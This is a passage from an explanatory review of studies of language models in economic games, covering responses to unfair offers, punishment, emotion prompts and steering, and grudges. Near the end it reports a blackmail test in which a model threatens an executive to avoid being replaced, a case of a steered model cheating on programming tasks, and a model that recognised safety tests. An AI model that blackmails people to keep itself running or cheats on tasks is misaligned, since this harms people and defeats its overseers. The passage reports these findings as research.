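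Their score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to what the person did. If the person refuses, a model that assigned refusal a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11, and one that assigned it 10% gets 2.30. Developers minimise the same kind of penalty in pretraining, so the score suits base models.

For each experiment, Binz and colleagues divided the average difference between the two versions of a model by the spread of the scores, a measure known as Cohen's *d*. Chat models trained to follow instructions were worse than their base models by 0.11 on average, and reasoning models were worse by 0.14. By the usual rule of thumb, even 0.2 is a small effect, but the difference was very consistent. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

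The gap between base models and chat models has also grown across successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and finally 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period. Outside researchers can't test the base versions of the leading commercial chatbots, so it is unknown whether the same is true of them.

Overconfidence can't fully explain why post-trained models score badly, because Binz and colleagues found that these models also guessed people's answers correctly less often than models without post-training. Overconfidence alone would lower a model's score without changing how often it guesses correctly. If people are split 60 to 40 between two answers, a model that puts 99% on the more popular one is penalised heavily whenever someone chooses the other, but its top answer is right as often as before.

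Further training does not always make a model less human-like. Centaur, which researchers trained further on people's choices in an earlier version of the collection, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than it had before that training, by 0.28. The effect of further training seems to depend on what developers train the model to do.

Little of this is specifically about rejection or punishment. Seven of the new experiments in Psych-201 are economic games. One is a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. It comes from a paper on how punishment affects such groups. None of the seven is labeled an Ultimatum Game or a bargaining game, although one is labeled only "social / economic games" and might include them. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every area they examined, but they give no separate result for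 punishment.

The two studies also share some data. Psych-201 includes both the repeated two-player games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used, so the studies' results on economic games are not independent of each other.

The two studies even seem to disagree about gambles and one-shot games, which post-trained models predicted better in one study but not in the other. A likely reason is that the model's input in Psych-201 includes a person's whole session. Even when each game lasts one round, the model can use the same person's choices in earlier games, and base models may be better at this. The scores also differ, since the penalty in Psych-201 increases when a model's probabilities are too high or too low, and a correlation doesn't measure that.

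### Early experiments with models as responders

Researchers began having language models play the responder several years before these comparisons. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) wrote prompts describing an ordinary Ultimatum Game over $10, covering every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Ms. Huang decides to", and they measured the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject". They repeated this with 10,000 pairs of names.

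Only the largest of the five models tested on this game, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, behaved much like people. It almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. The smaller models accepted about equally often whatever the offer. The prompt identified the players only by title and surname, but these also affected text-davinci-002's answers. A woman offered $2 by a man accepted 20% of the time on average, compared with 60% for a man offered $2 by a woman.

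Because text-davinci-002 was not a base model, this result does not show that larger models absorb the habit from text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists the base GPT-3 models as ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and puts the models whose names begin with "text-" on a separate list. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written or rated highly. The similarly named davinci-002 is a different model. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes it as not trained to follow instructions and as a replacement for the original base models.

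Every model that Aher and colleagues name in their list is from the tuned series or is a later chat model, so their experiment can't separate what the largest model learned in pretraining from what it learned afterwards. The model may also have recalled published results. To avoid this, they invented new materials for their other three experiments, but they used the Ultimatum Game in its familiar form.

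Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tested both base GPT-3 models and GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They collected everyday stories in which one person divides something with another, some written by paid writers and some by text-davinci-002, and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Larger tuned models were more likely to choose to reject a stingy offer, but size made little difference among the base models. In a separate set of stories about punishing someone who had broken an agreement, larger tuned models were more likely to choose a proportionate punishment over a harsh or lenient one, while larger base models were not.

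Chan and colleagues conclude that tuning is crucial. If larger models rejected stingy offers simply because they had learned more from human text, the larger base models should have rejected them too, but they did not. This result is the best early evidence that pretraining alone does not make models habitually refuse unfair offers.

But the game they used was not the usual one. The researchers found it hard to invent believable reasons why the proposer should lose his share as well, so in their version he keeps it whatever the receiver does. Refusing then costs the receiver money and does the proposer no harm, so it isn't costly punishment. It doesn't reduce inequality either. In the formula for fairness from the first section, accepting a share *s* is worth s − a(1 − 2s). Refusing now leaves the receiver with nothing and the proposer with 1 − s, which is worth −a(1 − s). The difference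 between the two is

[s − a(1 − 2s)] − [−a(1 − s)] = s(1 + a)

This is above zero for any positive offer, so someone who only dislikes having less than the proposer would always accept. A receiver who refuses here acts out of something more like wounded pride. A base model might well lack that tendency and still reject unfair offers when doing so would lower the proposer's payoff.

The flat results may also reflect how weak these models were. Models that pick their answers almost at random will show no trend with size. When the researchers asked the largest tuned model to play a hard-headed game theorist, its choices changed a great deal, but such instructions had little effect on the base models, which may have taken in little of the stories either. Some of the stories were also flawed. When the researchers checked 20 of the machine-written stories about sharing that their reviewers had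 approved, they disagreed with the approval in 28% of cases.

A direct test would give base models a range of offers in the ordinary one-shot Ultimatum Game and report how often they refuse, but none of these four studies did that. The prompts would need careful wording, because a base model that sees the rules and a plain question may continue with another question or more exam text instead of an answer. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the unfinished line of code in their prompts with a looser ending, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

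## Do post-trained models turn down unfair offers?

Post-trained models are easier to test than base models, because a researcher can ask them what they would accept. Araujo and Uhlig tested six: GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Mistral 7B, and R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They described the Ultimatum Game to each model and asked it to write a short reason and give the lowest share it would accept.

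The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The proposer was either a person or another AI, and the model answered either for itself or as an adviser to a human user. That makes 16 conditions, and the researchers ran each 50 times (100 in early runs), starting afresh each time. They also tested the same models as proposers.

| Model | Mean minimum acceptable share | Implied *a* | Mean offer as proposer |
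|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.002 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.12 | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.15 | 23.2% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 16.5% | 0.25 | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 1.3 | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 | 62.3% |

The values of *a* are arithmetic and don't come from Araujo and Uhlig. In the formula from the first section, a responder who dislikes being behind with strength *a* has a threshold of s = a/(1 + 2a). Solving for *a* gives

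a = s / (1 − 2s)

For Gemma 3 this is 0.118/(1 − 0.236), or about 0.15. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) puts typical human values at 0.6 to 1.0, which correspond to thresholds of 27% to 33%. Four of the six models are well below that range and two are above it. Mistral's 7.1 shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula goes to infinity as the threshold approaches 50%. A threshold of 45% gives 4.5, and 49% gives 24.5.

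### Stakes and opponents

The averages combine conditions in which some models answered very differently. R1-Distill 32B and Gemma 3 both would accept smaller shares of larger sums. In the lines Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the answers, R1-Distill's minimum falls from about 24% at $10 to 4% at $10,000, and Gemma's from 20% to 3%. People hardly lower the share they will accept until the sum is very large, as the experiments in Indonesia and India found. GPT-5 mini's minimum stayed at or below about 1% whatever the sum.

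Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite trend, but only when it answered for itself and the proposer was another AI. In that combination, its fitted minimum rose from 2% at $10 to 53% at $10,000. In the other combinations it never exceeded about 7%, so the average of 10% describes none of them well. The smaller Llama required at least half in every combination except this one, where it accepted much less. It's hard to see a stable disposition in either model's results.

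Part of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts. When the model advised a person, it had to name the lowest share that "I should accept", but when it played for itself, it had to name the lowest share that "you would accept". Someone might well advise a friend to take any offer but intend to refuse a bad one herself.

### Stated minimums and actual decisions

Stating a minimum also differs from deciding whether to accept an actual offer. Henrich's team held people to the minimum they gave, but Araujo and Uhlig's models never received an offer, so their stated minimums had no consequences. A person can easily say she'd never take less than 40% and then accept a lower offer of $2.

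Other researchers use the same shortcut. *BehaviorBench* (2026) asks the responder model for the smallest part of $100 that it would accept. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also asks for a minimum, but tells the model that it will reject anything lower and that both players will then get nothing. This is closer to the procedure used with people, because the model is setting a rule for its own decision.

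In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B actual offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. It began to accept only when the offer exceeded about 30. When Araujo and Uhlig had the same model state the minimum share of $100 it would accept, playing for itself, their fitted values were about 4% against a person and 19% against an AI. Llama 3.3 therefore seems to refuse offers well above its stated minimum, though the two prompts also differ in other ways. Its decisions were not very stable either. When Fan and colleagues added six worked examples of other decisions to the prompt, the threshold moved between about 10 and 40 tokens, depending on how many of the examples showed an offer being accepted.

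Mistral 7B was more consistent. In Bin Tareaf's version of the game, which also used actual offers, a Mistral 7B model had a threshold of 50 points out of 100. This is close to the average stated threshold of 47% for Araujo and Uhlig's Mistral 7B model.

Three generations of Google's Gemma behaved quite differently. In Corazzini and colleagues' games, where pools of 2 to 10 units were divided in whole units, Gemma 7B accepted almost any positive offer. Gemma 2 9B refused nearly every offer in Bin Tareaf's ordinary game. Gemma 3 27B gave a minimum acceptable offer of about 12%, but none of these studies tested whether it would keep to that minimum. The differences may come partly from the prompts, since each team wrote its own.

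Corazzini and colleagues nevertheless estimate Gemma 7B's dislike of being behind at 0.454, which they read as a weak inclination to punish unfavourable splits. The estimate may be too high, because the test used whole units. Suppose a model accepts 1 unit from a pool of N. Its threshold is then at most 1/N, and putting that into the formula gives

a = (1/N) / (1 − 2/N) = 1 / (N − 2)

For a pool of 10 this is 0.125, and for a pool of 4 it is 0.5. A pure payoff-maximiser, whose true *a* is zero, would also accept 1 unit and so get the same values. Smaller offers from a larger pool would distinguish it from a responder whose true *a* is above zero.

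The evidence from actual decisions is therefore limited to fairly small open models. Tak and colleagues' main responder, Qwen3-4B, was smaller still, and they studied how mood changes its rejections. The only commercial model in Araujo and Uhlig's set is GPT-5 mini, from 2025. None of these studies gave the leading models of 2026 a series of low offers to accept or reject, so we can't infer from them what current chatbots would do.

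### Three kinds of answer

Araujo and Uhlig group the models' answers into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model maximises its payoff, offering next to nothing and accepting almost anything. In "human mode", it offers a fair share and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", seen mainly in proposers, it gives away considerably more than half.

The same model can make very different offers depending on whom it plays for. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but recommended offering only about 20% when it advised a person. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that when it played for itself against another AI, it gave up 96% of the most it could have earned. The wording of the task may explain some of this. The prompt gave the model $10 "to distribute", and the answer form had fields called "keep" and "distribute". A model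 might put the whole $10 under "distribute" because that was the sum to be divided.

As responders, most models came close to accepting any positive offer, and their written reasons often used backward induction to justify this. Models that made altruistic offers as proposers mostly wrote about the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 so that the person would be more likely to get something.

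Written reasons are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Models kept writing about fairness even when they moved away from an equal split as the stakes or the opponent changed. Some cited "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, although this game has one round. Others described an overly generous split as a Nash equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig list this among the loose or wrong uses of game theory, but it can be correct. If the responder plans to reject anything below $9, offering $9 is a best reply, just as $4 was in the first section's example, although the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

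The researchers also cite the models' written reasons as evidence against the "parrot" reading, but a model could reproduce a familiar result without mentioning it. Fan and colleagues instead examined Llama 3.3's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into features people can label. During the Ultimatum Game, the most active features concerned payoffs in social settings, cooperation and competition, and the language of offers. A less active feature concerned the procedures of research studies. Part of the model apparently responds to the prompt's resemblance to an experiment, though this may not affect the decision.

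### Do models expect to be rejected?

If a model has learned that people refuse unfair offers, that should affect what it proposes. The simplest test is to compare its offers in the Ultimatum Game with its gifts in the Dictator Game, where the other player can't refuse and people give about 12 percentage points less.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran this test on ten models. They adapted the instructions from the experiment in Northeast India and used stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in every condition. The prompts asked the models to respond as if they were human, so the results don't show how the models play without that instruction.

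| Model | Mean Ultimatum Game offer | Offered more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The human proposers in India offered 19% on average. Only half the models offered more when the other player could refuse, and the other half offered more when refusal was impossible. Newer models were not consistently better, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was in the first group and Sonnet 4.5 was in the second.

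Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that failed don't understand the difference between the games. However, the prompts used instructions from the experiment in India, which its researchers had written to encourage low offers. The Ultimatum Game prompt explained at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the smallest offer earns the proposer the most. A model that believed this would have no reason to expect rejection. The dictator prompt also recommended giving as little as possible, but more briefly. The longer argument might have pushed some models' Ultimatum Game offers below their dictator gifts. Testing the models with neutral versions of both prompts would show whether they really ignore the risk of rejection.

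DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows how knowledge about people can affect a model's offers. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was 1 rupee, but it sometimes offered much more. In one example with 20 rupees, it wrote that a rational responder should accept 1 rupee but that people in studies reject low offers, and it considered offering 5 instead. A model can make this prediction about others without being inclined to reject low offers itself.

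Models' offers often bear little relation to what they accept. R1-Distill 32B advised people to offer an AI 10%. When it played the AI in the same situation, its stated minimum ranged from about 27% at $10 to 13% at $10,000, so it would have refused the offer it recommended at every amount. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B both offered 22% on average, but Gemma refused nearly every offer and Qwen accepted every one. The models may have learned to propose and to respond as separate habits.

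### Did preference training make some models so generous?

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the altruistic mode comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference optimisation. If people prefer polite and helpful answers, training on those preferences may produce a model that gives away too much. This explanation is plausible, and it would matter to a company that wants an AI agent to negotiate on its behalf.

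Araujo and Uhlig didn't test any base models, even though developers publish base versions of many Llama and Gemma models. So they can't tell whether the generosity appeared in post-training or was already there. All six of their models had some form of post-training, yet their average offers ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%. If post-training is the cause, the details of each developer's method must matter a great deal.

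A polite model should also accept low offers as a responder. Llama 3.3 70B fits this on average, offering 44% and stating a minimum of 10%. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B don't, because they offered more than 60% but wanted at least 36% and 47%, respectively, as responders. Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruism, but a model that only maximised its own payoff would accept it too, so even a low minimum is ambiguous.

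In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig write that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". On that account, a model offers $9 out of $10 mostly because it is trying too hard to avoid a refusal, rather than out of kindness. This fits the models' written reasons, but those are unreliable. The caution would also have to be extreme, since most people accept half. Avoiding refusal also can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave away more than a third of the money in the dictator game, where the other player couldn't refuse. Testing the altruistic models in that game would help separate the two explanations, and testing their base versions would show whether post-training is responsible for their offers.

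## Do models pay to punish unfairness, and does anger-like language drive it?

Third-party punishment tests whether a player will give something up because of how somebody else fared. The observer who pays to punish has suffered nothing, whereas a responder who rejects a low offer is reacting to an insult to herself. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the observer's choice to 1,159 people and four post-trained models: GPT-3.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also asked players how they felt, to find out whether something like anger leads models to punish.

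### The observer's choice

In each round, two players have earned 30 points together. Player 1 decides how to split them, from 15 each to 20 for himself and 10 for Player 2, who has to accept. The observer sees the split and gets 10 points of her own. She can let the split stand and keep her points, or pay that round's cost, between 0 and 9 points, to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. The six splits and ten costs combine to make 60 rounds. Each round has a new pair of players, so the observer can't benefit from changing how a player behaves later.

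Wu and colleagues created 1,017 agents from each of four models, 4,068 in all. Agents of the same model differed only in their persona prompts, each of which described one of the 1,017 people in the main experiment by age, gender and scores on five questionnaires. One questionnaire measures how indignant people feel when they see others suffer injustice, so each agent had a score for sensitivity to unfairness before the game began. Agents without personas behaved less like people. The large number of agents makes the averages precise, but they describe only these four models.

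The models had no real money at stake, and the human participants had very little. Points were worth 0.01 yuan each, so even the most expensive punishment cost participants about one US cent.

### A jump at 16 to 14

The models punished much more often than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 34.8 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30% of the time, these odds ratios would mean that o3-mini punished about 83% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 95%.

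People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models mostly accepted 15:15 and punished every split from 16:14 to 20:10 at about the same high rate. They seemed to follow a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. People's gradual increase may partly come from averaging, since individuals with sharp but different thresholds would produce a smooth curve as a group. All the agents of one model might share a single threshold.

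A wish for equality between the two players doesn't explain the models' behaviour. At 16:14, punishment leaves Player 1 with nothing and Player 2 with 14, widening the gap from 2 points to 14. Punishment widens the gap at every unequal split except 20:10, where it stays at 10 points.

Envy doesn't explain it either. The observer starts with 10 points, always fewer than Player 1, so she might punish because she dislikes being behind. In the formula from the first section, extended to three players, she loses *a* times the average amount by which she trails the other two. If Player 2 has *y* points and punishment costs *c*, punishing rather than accepting changes her utility by

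(a/2)(20 − y − c) − c

With *a* = 1, this is above zero at costs of 0 and 1 for both 15:15 and 16:14, and at costs of 0 to 3 for 20:10. An envious observer would therefore treat 15:15 and 16:14 alike, but the models treated them very differently.

The models' behaviour looks more like punishment for breaking a rule. But the only penalty available was to take everything from Player 1, so the game can't show whether the models would have chosen a milder one for a small offence.

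Cost affected punishment less in most of the models than in people. Among people, every 3 points or so of extra cost more than halved the odds of punishing, even though 3 points were worth less than half a US cent. The effect was weaker in the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and weaker still in DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. It also reported negative feelings after equal splits, so its choices may not reflect an understanding of the game.

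The models' strictness is surprising given the results for responders. Player 2 gets 47% of the sum in a 16:14 split, and five of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested had an average minimum acceptable share below that. Some of the contrast may come from the two studies using different models. But a post-trained model could also be stricter about unfairness to others than about unfairness to itself. Cook and colleagues suggested that models learn in post-training which answers people approve of, and people may well admire someone who defends a stranger more than someone who turns down money over an insult.

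### Asking the players how they feel

Players rated how pleasant their feelings were (valence) and how intense they were (arousal), each from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after deciding. After unfair splits, the models' valence ratings were 19 to 48 points lower than people's. In every model except GPT-3.5, negative ratings were also more closely associated with punishment than in people. These three models gave higher valence ratings after punishing than after letting a split stand, and for R1 the difference was 51 points larger than for people.

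Wu and colleagues then trained a separate program to predict each decision from the unfairness of the split, the cost and the two ratings, and calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. For people, unfairness contributed most (34%), followed by cost (31%) and valence (21%). For o3-mini and R1, valence contributed most, at 43% and 41%. They conclude that these models weigh emotion more heavily than people do. But an agent gives its rating in response to the same split, shortly before it decides, so the rating could predict the decision well simply because both come from the same judgement of the split.

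To test whether emotion affects the decision, the researchers ran all the agents through the 60 rounds again without any mention of emotion. The agents punished less, so telling a model to reflect on its feelings and report them made it more likely to punish.

The table compares this effect with the correlation between valence and punishment when the players reported their feelings. The figures in the last column are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

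| Player | Correlation between valence and punishment | Asking about feelings multiplied the odds of punishing by |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 169 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5.5 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2.1 |

Across these four models, the more closely a model's reported feelings were tied to punishment, the less the question changed its decisions. GPT-3.5's ratings had almost no connection with its decisions, yet the question changed its behaviour most. If the question worked by bringing out a feeling that then drives punishment, the order should be the opposite. The pattern suggests instead that the question itself affects decisions, whatever rating the model gives. Four models are too few to settle this, however, and when a model punishes nearly every unequal split, its decisions vary too little for its ratings to correlate with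 them much.

The test on people was smaller and had a different design. Seventy-six people made five decisions without the emotion question, ten with it, and five more without it. They saw harsher splits than the agents did, with Player 2 receiving between 10% and 23% of the money. They punished somewhat more when they had to report their feelings, and the effect partly persisted after the question was removed.

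Another 66 people solved two simple sums instead and clicked on the answers on the same grid that the others used to report their feelings. This didn't change how often they punished, so pausing to click on a grid doesn't explain the effect of the emotion question. People who reported feelings also punished more than people who did sums, but the difference was small, and the statistical test seems to treat ten decisions by the same person as independent.

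In the main text, Wu and colleagues report the results of the arithmetic task only for people. For the models, they compare a prompt that asks about feelings with one that doesn't, so we can't tell whether a different extra question would have had the same effect.

### An emotion-like state or a familiar script

Wu and colleagues argue from their experiment that models did not merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from training text. They suggest that the decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state. But a model that only predicts text could produce both the correlation and the effect of the question.

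Suppose a model is equally likely to respond as an indignant bystander, who punishes 90% of the time, or a detached one, who punishes 20% of the time. On average, it punishes 55% of the time. Suppose the prompt first asks for a rating, and the indignant bystander gives a strongly negative one 80% of the time, while the detached bystander does so 20% of the time. After the model writes a strongly negative rating, the probability that it is responding as the indignant bystander rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of punishment rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. After a milder rating, the chance of punishment is 34%. The ratings therefore predict punishment even if nothing in the model works like an emotion.

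In this example the average stays at 55%, because half the ratings are strongly negative and half are mild, and 55% is the mean of 76% and 34%. The average would rise only if the question shifted the weights before the model answered. That is quite likely, because stories and essays that describe a bystander's feelings about an injustice are often about bystanders who do something. If the question alone raised the weight of the indignant bystander to 0.8, the average would rise to 76%.

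This may be part of what happens in people too, since a person asked to describe her feelings may infer that they should matter. With models, researchers could start with the arithmetic task, then ask about feelings unrelated to the split, such as how the agent feels about the weather. If that question raised punishment as much as asking about feelings toward the split, emotional vocabulary would be enough to cause the effect. If only feelings about the split mattered, the model would at least be responding to the unfairness, though it could still be following a script.

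### Sad and disgusted responders

Wu and colleagues asked models to report an emotion without telling them which one to have. Tak and colleagues imposed particular emotions, either by describing the emotion in a prompt or by steering. Steering adds a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it runs. Tak and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion, and two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

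Sadness and disgust made most of these models reject more Ultimatum Game offers, as they had earlier with Qwen3-4B. The offers covered every whole-dollar amount below half of totals from $5 to $15. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 was the main exception, with weaker or opposite effects.

The researchers' explanation that the training data covers these effects well is plausible, because psychologists published the same effects in people in 2007 and 2010. A model could have learned from summaries of those studies that sad responders reject more offers. It could also have learned this from stories about sad people, but the stories would have to be quite specific, because most readers would probably expect anger rather than sadness to make someone refuse money.

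When prompted with an emotion, a model typically considered calmly, in its written reasoning, what someone with that emotion would do and then did it, often to an extreme. With steering, the reasoning itself became emotional, and the changes in behaviour were smaller and less reliable but often more like those in people. Tak and colleagues compare prompting to having a theory of how emotions work and steering to simulating an emotion. The emotion question in the punishment game is closer to prompting, since it mentions emotion in the prompt.

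Tak and colleagues tested anger in short legal cases, such as one about a salesman who hides a defect in a used car, but not in the Ultimatum Game. Anger makes people assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment. Steering towards anger usually had the same effect on models that reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, the effect shrank in some models and disappeared or reversed in others. The models gave up no money to recommend harsh punishments, so these ratings are weaker evidence of vengefulness than paying to punish would be.

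The imposed emotion may also not have been anger as people know it. Angry people recommend less public assistance for those in need, but the "angry" models often recommended more. The researchers suspect they may have induced something closer to moral outrage or compassion.

### Anger inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for representations of emotion inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a list of 171 emotion words, including "angry", "vengeful" and "spiteful". For each word, the model wrote about 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is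 a direction in the model's activity, called an emotion vector, that is specific to one emotion.

The "angry" vector became active in situations that would anger many people. In one example, a user asked for features to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. The vector was active while the model reasoned about the harm to the players, and less active after it refused. Like the observer in the punishment game, the model wasn't a victim, but unlike the observer, it gave up nothing by refusing.

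Sofroniew and colleagues think that models largely inherit these representations from pretraining, since keeping track of characters' feelings helps to predict text. Much the same vectors were active for users and for characters in stories, so they weren't specific to Claude's persona. When the researchers gave the base model and the post-trained model the same prompts, the patterns of emotional activity were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. They used the same vectors for both models, assuming that post-training had not changed what the vectors mean. They consider this reasonable but didn't measure how far the directions had moved.

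Post-training changed how active some of the vectors were just before the model replied. "Spiteful" and "obstinate" fell, as did cheerful ones such as "playful" and "enthusiastic", while "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable" rose. The researchers suggest that training pushed the assistant away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility. Less spite and obstinacy might make a model less likely to turn down money out of pride. However, the researchers don't single out anger as one of the changes, and they tested no bargaining or punishment games.

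Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a chatbot does its work by playing a character, so whatever it uses to represent that character's emotions can affect what it does, even if the model is only simulating the character. If they are right, a familiar script and an emotion-like state could both shape a model's response. A question about feelings could call up the script of an outraged bystander, and the model could carry out that script partly through its representation of anger.

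Such a state would still differ from a person's anger in that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to write. The researchers found no sign of a continuously active mood, though they caution that their method could have missed one, and that a model can look back at earlier text to recover an emotion when it becomes relevant again. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

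Combining this method with the punishment game would be a better test than asking for ratings. Researchers could measure the "angry" vector while a model reads about a 16:14 split, without asking about feelings in the prompt, then reduce the vector's activity and see whether the model punishes less. If it still punished just as often, anger would probably not be the cause, even if its written reasoning sounded outraged.

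Emotional words can be a poor guide to what is happening inside a model. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they steered it strongly against the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they steered it strongly towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its writing. Wu and colleagues found that R1 used more emotional terms in its reasoning than people did in explaining their choices, but such word counts may reveal little about what caused a decision.

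Sofroniew and colleagues also steered anger in a blackmail test. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised such tests too often. The model played a company's assistant, which learns from emails that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and equally strong steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero.

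Anger had a less regular effect. A small amount increased blackmail, but larger amounts reduced it, apparently because they disrupted the model's planning. At the strongest setting, the model told the whole company about the affair. This harmed the executive, but it also removed the model's only means of stopping the replacement, because the blackmail threat depended on the affair staying secret.

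## Do models retaliate and hold grudges in repeated games?

The observers in Wu and colleagues' game never met the same players twice. When the same players meet repeatedly, one may retaliate only to teach the other to cooperate. Its behavior after the other resumes cooperating reveals more about its disposition than the retaliation does.

### Tit-for-tat and the grim strategy

Researchers usually study retaliation and grudges with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) uses typical payoffs. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

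A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A grim player also starts by cooperating, but once the other player defects, it defects in every later round.

The grim strategy can make sense even for players who care only about points. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *d*. Against a grim player, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − d) points on average, while defecting earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

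3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which is true whenever *d* is at least one half. The threat is also subgame perfect when both players are grim, because once both are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

A single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between two grim players. Suppose each defects by accident 1% of the time. They are still cooperating after 40 rounds only if none of their 80 moves was a mistake, which has a probability of 0.99^80, or about 45%. After 100 rounds, the probability is 13%. Once cooperation ends, each player earns about 1 point a round instead of 3.

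Tit-for-tat players lose less. After one mistake, they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round until another mistake breaks the pattern. If each ignores a third of the other's defections, a mistake leads to only two retaliations on average before both cooperate again.

### Measuring a grudge

A simple measure of a grudge is how often a player defects *k* rounds after the other player's last defection:

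G(k) = P(defect | the other player last defected k rounds ago)

For tit-for-tat, G(1) is 100% and G(k) is zero from the second round on. For the grim strategy, G(k) is 100% for every k. It is also 100% for a player who always defects and holds no grudge, so researchers need to subtract the rate at which the player defects against a partner who has never defected. This baseline differs widely between models. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

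A high G(k) can have other causes even after this correction. A cautious player may defect because it expects the other to defect again. A payoff-seeking player may have noticed that defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3. A language model may be continuing the pattern of defections in the record.

Researchers could separate these causes by changing one round. Suppose the other player defected in round 10 and has cooperated ever since. In round 20, the software announces that this is the last round and that the other player has already locked in cooperation, so a cautious player no longer needs to defect for protection. The researchers also cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 2, so defecting is no longer profitable. A player who still defects gives up 1 point to take 3 from the other, with no later rounds in which to benefit.

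To test separately for copying, the researchers could run the same game with a record in which a former partner, who has since left, defected in round 10. A model that was copying would defect about as often as before, while one with a grudge would defect mainly when playing the partner who had defected. None of the experiments described below includes all of these controls.

### Older models

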